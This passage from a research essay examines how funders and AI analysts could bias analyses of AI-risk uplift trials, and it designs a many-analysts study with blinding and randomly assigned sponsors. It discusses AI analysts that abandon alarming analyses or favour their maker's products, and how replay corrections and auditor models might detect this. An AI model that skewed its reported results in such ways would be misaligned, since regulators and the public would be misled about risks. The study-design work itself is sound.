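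The method requires the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to recognise when another run has made the same choice. The agent must also choose that analysis reasonably often, which an open-ended prompt makes unlikely. The samples have to be much smaller than the full dataset, which is a serious obstacle in the trials that matter most for AI risk. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence, so a random sample of 30 would include about two of the nine.

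A more basic limitation is that replaying can't detect a lean that doesn't depend on the data. An AI analyst might count drop-outs as failures in every uplift trial, which leans towards reassurance. It would choose that analysis equally often in both piles, so the correction would leave its P value unchanged. Replaying does detect analysts that react to results. If an analyst abandoned an analysis when it looked alarming, $a_1$ would be smaller than $a_0$ and the corrected P value would fall. The m-value might detect the habit of always counting drop-outs as failures, provided that the agents in the comparison set don't share it.

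### A company's model and the company's risks

Many of the best AI analysts are made by the companies whose products are being studied. If Anthropic used Claude to analyse a trial of how much Claude helps novices in a laboratory, the company's staff or the model could bias the analysis.

Even with an unbiased model, the staff could run 60 analyses for about $100, publish the most convenient one and truthfully report that an AI had done it. The replay correction wouldn't catch this, because it assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing the data. It accounts for the agent's choices but not for those of the person who keeps restarting it. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. That would expose instructions like the ones that reversed Claude Code's verdicts, but not unreported runs.

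The model itself might favour its maker if training gave it a good opinion of the company or its products, or lean the other way if training made it cautious about AI risks. The four experiments in this section don't test for either bias. The nearest evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues, who had Claude and Qwen models analyse METR's trial of programmers. The models differed considerably in how often they concluded that AI had slowed the programmers down, but they also differ in skill and statistical habits, so the companies' interests are only one possible reason.

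The auditor in that experiment was a Claude model too. The table shows the share of runs that it rejected across all three datasets.

| Analyst | Neutral persona | Most aggressive persona | All personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (same model as the auditor) | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

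The auditor rejected runs by its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, least often. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, or the auditor may have favoured work done the way it would do it. The auditor didn't favour all Anthropic's models, since it rejected neutral runs by Claude Haiku as often as those by Qwen3 Coder. It also rejected nearly half of Sonnet's aggressive runs. Auditing the same transcripts with another company's model would help to distinguish these explanations.

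A direct test of the analysts would keep the data the same and change only the product's name. In this invented example, Claude and GPT each analyse the same uplift trial many times. The organisers tell them in some runs that the novices used Claude, and in others that they used GPT. The table gives the average uplift each reports.

| | Told that the novices used Claude | Told that the novices used GPT |
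|---|---|---|
| Claude as analyst | 5 points | 7 points |
| GPT as analyst | 8 points | 7 points |

Claude reports 2 points less uplift when it thinks the product is Claude, and GPT reports 1 point less when it thinks the product is GPT. On average, the models lean 1.5 points towards making their own maker's product look safer. Averaging the two differences cancels any general tendency of one model to report higher numbers, and any belief both models share about which product is more dangerous. With 20 runs in each cell, the test would cost about $135 at the price Miao and colleagues paid. The organisers would need a trial that neither model had seen in training, since a model that recognised the data would identify the product the novices had really used.

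Using a rival company's model for the analysis wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because the rival may benefit if its competitor's product looks dangerous. To check a company's analysis by rerunning it, an outsider also needs the same version of the model, which the company can withdraw at any time. If the model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and rerun the analysis.

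## Designing a study in which funding is the variable

An AI analyst with a persona can't show how a grant affects a human analyst. Testing that requires human analysts with different funders to work on the same data. Nobody seems to have published such a study on AI risk. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, although it would have missed a study still under way or published only in a journal. The methods for one already exist, mostly in psychology and forensic science.

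*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) is a good starting point. It lists ten practices that the team agreed on with a panel of about 50 methodologists. Organisers should set a minimum number of analysts and eligibility rules before recruiting anyone. They should keep their own expectations to themselves, stop analysts from discussing their work until all have reported, and publish every analysis unless its author withdraws it.

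### The data and the question

The organisers first need a dataset whose results the analysts don't know. METR's time-horizon records can be analysed in many ways, but most people in the field have seen the published figures. An uplift trial whose owners agreed to hold back the results would be better. The analysts should get the raw records, because the DACA experiment suggested that whoever cleans the data can shift everyone's estimates.

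Few such datasets are available today. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) urges funders of uplift studies to require grantees to preregister their studies and deposit their data in secure repositories, which would make more datasets available. Aczel and colleagues suggest giving analysts simulated data when the real records are too sensitive to share, then running their finished code on the real records. A company could then contribute a trial without releasing its participants' records.

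The organisers need at least one dataset on what models can do and one on the harm they cause, and should analyse them separately, because a company might be biased in opposite directions on the two.

The organisers should also ask teams each question twice. In the first round, teams would answer it as a policymaker might ask it ("Does this model help beginners make a pathogen?") and state which quantity they chose to estimate. In the second, every team would estimate the same quantity, such as the difference between trial arms in the share of all randomised participants who finish the procedure within eight weeks, whether or not they kept using the model. If results differed by funder only in the first round, the difference would come from how the teams interpreted the question. The vague version has to come first, since a team that had seen the precise one would probably reuse it.

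### Sorting teams by funder

Many teams are hard to assign to a single funding group. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, paid for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), but OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT, and the researchers thanked two people at the company for technical help. An organiser who looked only at grants would call this a government study, and would also miss METR's dependence on AI companies for access to their models.

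*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests other things to record: whether a team runs models itself or works with other people's results, how long its access lasts, how many sources it relies on, and whether it can choose its subject and publish without a provider's approval or goodwill. The organisers could separately record money, access and permission to publish. For the main comparison, they could count a team as company-funded if more than half of its research income over the past three years came from AI companies, and use the same rule to identify philanthropy-funded teams. Teams with mixed or government funding could take part but would be excluded from that comparison.

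Before anyone sees the data, each analyst should say how dangerous they think AI is, which result they expect and which they would welcome. An outside body could hold the answers until every team has reported, so that nobody has a reason to soften them for the organisers.

The main comparison should not adjust for people's views about AI. A philanthropy may fund people because they worry about AI, and adjusting for worry would remove any difference in results that comes from this selection. A second comparison, with the adjustment, would show whether funding predicts results among people with similar views.

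### Teams with a funder and teams given one

If company-funded teams reported less uplift than philanthropy-funded teams, the money might not be the reason. The two groups would also differ in training, colleagues, experience with AI models and opinions. The same problem arises in health research. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero describes how reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke were almost 90 times as likely to conclude that it was not harmful if the tobacco industry had sponsored them. Even a difference that large can't show whether the industry changed its reviewers' minds or found reviewers who already agreed with it.

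In US courts, experts hired by opposing sides tend to score the same sex offender's risk in ways that suit whoever hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish selection effects, in which lawyers choose experts who already favour their side, from allegiance effects, in which experts come to favour the side that pays them. Separating the two effects requires randomly assigning experts to sides.

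Murrie and his colleagues therefore paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders, and randomly led them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, each expert received $400 and met an actor posing as a lawyer, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores, and the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments. The abstract of *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. Many experts said afterwards that they knew about allegiance in general but did not think it affected them, so asking analysts whether their funder influences them would probably reveal little.

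A study of AI risk could do this without deception. An AI company and a safety philanthropy could each put up half the money, and the organisers could draw lots to decide which of them hired each analyst. The contract would name the sponsor and promise that the sponsor would read the report and commission later work from some of its analysts. A third group, paid by a body with no stake in AI, would provide a baseline for judging which sponsor's analysts had shifted their results. The forensic experiment had no such group, so it couldn't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low.

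| | Teams' existing funders | Sponsors assigned by lot |
|---|---|---|
| What a gap measures | All the differences between the groups, including whom funders choose | The effect of knowing who is paying for this job |
| What it leaves out | The cause of the gap | Years of dependence on a funder, and funders' choice of people |
| Possible analysts | People who already have such funding | Any competent statistician |
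| Most useful for | A reader deciding how far to discount a funder's studies | Someone deciding how to pay for future studies |

If the gap were 4 points among existing funders and 1 point among assigned sponsors, the remaining 3 points would come from selection, long dependence on a funder, or both. A regulator reading a company's study might care only about the full 4-point gap.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who paid the auditors measuring industrial plants' pollution. The plants had previously chosen and paid these auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of 473 plants moved to a new system in which the organisers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting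 Firms* that auditors under the new system were more truthful and that the plants then cut their emissions. The organisers also had independent agencies recheck some of the readings, and in the second year they paid a bonus for accuracy. The experiment is good evidence for these changes combined, which a regulator could copy for AI evaluations, but it doesn't show what changing the payer would do by itself.

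### Hiding the answer from the analysts

The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called in 2015 for wider use of blind analysis, in which analysts make their decisions on altered data. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that a computer stores the real results but displays them with random noise, a hidden bias or scrambled labels until the analysts have finished. They can run more analyses afterwards, but must report these as post-blind and therefore less credible. Some particle physicists and cosmologists consider the method essential, and MacCoun thinks it particularly valuable for politicised topics.

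Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, split the work between a data manager, who alters the records, and an analyst. The analyst writes all the code on the altered data and registers the code before receiving the real data. The method of alteration matters a good deal. The table shows the average uplift that an analyst of the invented trial would see under two methods of blinding.

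| Data | Drop-outs count as failures | Drop-outs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 3 points | 10 points |
| Group labels shuffled | 0 points | 0 points |
| Outcomes shuffled among the 660 people who stayed | −5 points | 0 points |

If the group labels are shuffled, the analyst can't tell which way of handling the drop-outs would raise the uplift, but also can't see how uneven the drop-out was, which is the most important warning in the data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen shuffled outcomes instead, because most checks on an experiment depend on knowing who was in which group. Here, that would let the analyst see the uneven drop-out, but also that leaving out the drop-outs raises the uplift by 5 points. An analyst who wanted an alarming result would then know to leave them out, even without having seen the real result. A reasonable compromise is to shuffle the labels and have each analyst write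 down in advance what to do if drop-out proves uneven.

Blinding prevents some of the behaviour that a study of lean is meant to measure, so the organisers could give blinded data to a random half of the teams on each side. If the gap between funders appeared only among the teams that could see their results, analysts would be reacting to those results. If it appeared in both halves, the lean would come from habits or beliefs that analysts brought with them.

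An earlier project showed that blinding is practical on this scale. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* reports on 120 teams that used the same data to answer the same questions. The 59 teams with blinded data departed from their plans less often than the 61 that preregistered, and the two methods took about the same time.

### Opponents as co-organisers

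In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. A researcher from an AI company and one from a safety philanthropy could jointly choose the datasets, the estimand, which direction of effect counts as alarming, and the cut-off, with a neutral chair to break ties. Each would also write down a prediction. Neither could easily complain afterwards that the other had rigged the question.

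Agreeing on a plan in advance doesn't prevent every dispute. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen repeated three published experiments for a larger project that had asked the original authors to review the plans. Once the results were in, some of those authors raised concerns about the quality of the data and errors in the code. Some of the concerns were reasonable, but by then everyone knew whether the original finding had held up, and people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose giving critics the blinded data and the finished code so that they can object before anyone sees the results. In a funding study, a company's representative who thought 20 participants' records were unreliable would have to say so without knowing whether removing them would raise the uplift.

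Opposing funders can still share an interest. A company may like a dataset that makes its models look powerful, and a philanthropy may like the same dataset because powerful models look dangerous. Neither would have much reason to object if its tests were too easy.

### Scoring the work and comparing the sides

Each team would submit one main estimate per question, a written conclusion, its code and a log of the analyses it tried and rejected. Borjas and Breznau think recording how researchers arrive at a specification may be the most promising next step.

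Reviewers from both sides would then score each description of a method without seeing the team's name, its funder or its result. Comparing their scores would show whether they rated their own side's methods more highly. Aczel and colleagues allow organisers to leave out analyses with major errors if they document the reasons and publish the omitted results in a supplement. The people who make those decisions should not know which side a team is on.

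The organisers would also have to decide how to treat teams that withdraw. If company-funded teams tended to withdraw after getting alarming results, the remaining teams' results would look more reassuring than those of the whole group. This is the same drop-out problem as in the uplift trial. The organisers should report withdrawals for each side and show how much they could have changed the result.

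The organisers should register their comparisons before releasing any data. The main one would compare the two sides' average headline estimates without controlling for analytic choices, since a lean affects the estimates through those choices. They could also compare the share of teams on each side that call the result alarming and the share that report a large uplift, in case one side mainly avoids unwelcome results.

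The organisers also have funders and opinions, so they could write their analysis code with the two sides randomly labelled A and B, and ask two outside statisticians to analyse the same submissions.

### How many teams it would take

The usual formula for the number of teams on each side is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{SD}{gap}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{SD}{gap}\right)^2$$

*SD* is the standard deviation of the estimates within each side, and *gap* is the difference between the two averages. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

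The immigration experiment gives rough values for both the spread of estimates and the gap between groups. The 10th and 90th percentiles of its estimates were −0.071 and 0.052, which would imply an SD of about 0.048 if the estimates followed a normal curve. The raw gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033, so a study would need about 34 teams on each side. If funding had half that effect, the study would need four times as many teams.

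This arithmetic is rough and may be too optimistic. The 0.048 is the spread across individual models, but a study of headline results needs the spread across teams. The unadjusted gap between equally weighted teams in that experiment had a standard error of about 0.03, which implies a spread across teams of about 0.08. The gap is also disputed.

| Assumption | Gap ÷ SD | Teams on each side |
|---|---|---|
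| Largest effect in the forensic experiment | 0.85 | 22 |
| Raw immigration gap, spread of models | 0.69 | 34 |
| Raw immigration gap, spread of teams | 0.41 | 93 |
| Half the raw gap, spread of models | 0.34 | 133 |

In the invented uplift trial, suppose that 60% of company-funded teams and 40% of philanthropy-funded teams count drop-outs as failures and report 3 points, while the rest leave drop-outs out and report 10. The company-funded teams would average 5.8 points and the philanthropy-funded teams 7.2, and it would take about 95 teams in each group to detect that difference reliably.

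A study with too few teams could mislead people. With ten teams on each side and the first set of immigration figures, it would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gap of 0.033. The measured gap would need to reach about 0.042 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap.

Nobody seems to have published a count of independent teams that analyse AI risk data. The earlier experiments had up to 164 teams, but they recruited from whole disciplines. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists in uplift studies, and the air-pollution reanalysis attracted 13 applicants, although its question was of national importance. Finding 34 company-funded teams that are free to publish looks difficult, and finding 133 looks impossible.

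There are also few companies, and teams that share a funder may resemble one another. If *n* teams are spread evenly over *k* companies, and a fraction ρ of the variance between teams comes from differences between companies, the teams carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n/k - 1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. With six companies and ρ = 0.1, the organisers would need 71 company-funded teams to match 34 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of teams could not match more than 60, so a study that needed 133 could never reach its target. The philanthropic side has the same problem if a few large funders pay for most of the work.

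Randomly assigning sponsors to analysts removes most of these limits, because the analysts don't have to work on AI. The hundred-study project recruited 457 people, enough for three groups of 93. Giving each analyst two datasets of the same type would reduce the number of analysts needed. If an analyst's deviations on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.2, about what the DACA researchers showed between their first two rounds, the number needed per group falls from 34 to 20.

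Bertran and colleagues note that human many-analysts studies take months or years of coordination. A pilot with AI analysts could help with planning by identifying the datasets that leave the most room for disagreement, although the spread of results among AI analysts may be a poor guide to the spread among people.

### What the study would miss

The study couldn't detect errors in the data that all the teams share. Under Gujarat's old audit system, for example, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. If the organisers had given those reports to 100 independent teams, the teams would have agreed, whoever funded them, that most plants obeyed the law.

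The study would also give every analyst the same question and data, so it could not detect how funding affects which questions get studied or which results get published. A company that pays for trials of how AI helps doctors, and none of how it helps poisoners, influences what the public knows without biasing any analysis. Oostrom, an economist, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders, and told Drug Discovery News that most of the sponsorship effect came from publication bias. If the same is true of AI, the study would measure only the smaller part of funding's effect.

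Analysts may also behave better when they know that others are working on the same data and that their code will become public. The organisers could avoid mentioning funding and describe the project as a study of how analysts differ, which is true but incomplete. Aczel and colleagues advise treating analysts whose behaviour is under study like other human participants, so an ethics board would have to approve this. Even then, $400 and a hint of later work are a weaker incentive than a career that depends on one funder. A study that found no bias from funding would therefore provide little evidence about a team whose next three years of salary depend on the answer.

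### Whether to run it

The best argument against the study is that people would misread it. A company or philanthropy could cite a null result as proof that its research is unbiased, even though the study had not looked at which trials that funder ran or published. A positive result might persuade readers to dismiss sound research because of who paid for it. A version of the study that relied on existing funders would probably be too small to give a clear answer.

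The case for running this study is that only the analysis stage allows everything except the analyst to be held constant, and that a null result would be informative if the study were large enough. With 34 analysts per side and the 2.5 points of noise assumed for the invented trial, the 95% interval would extend about 1.2 points in each direction. If the measured gap were close to zero, readers could rule out a lean of 3 points, which is enough to change a headline, at least for analysts hired under those conditions.

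The version with assigned sponsors seems worth its cost. Three groups of 34 analysts would cost $40,800 at the forensic experiment's fee. Ten times that fee is closer to fair pay for a careful reanalysis and would bring the total to $408,000, about a fifth of the cost of the novice trial by Hong and colleagues. The version with existing funders should wait until someone has counted the available teams. In the meantime, funders could require every uplift trial to deposit its records, because neither version can start without them.
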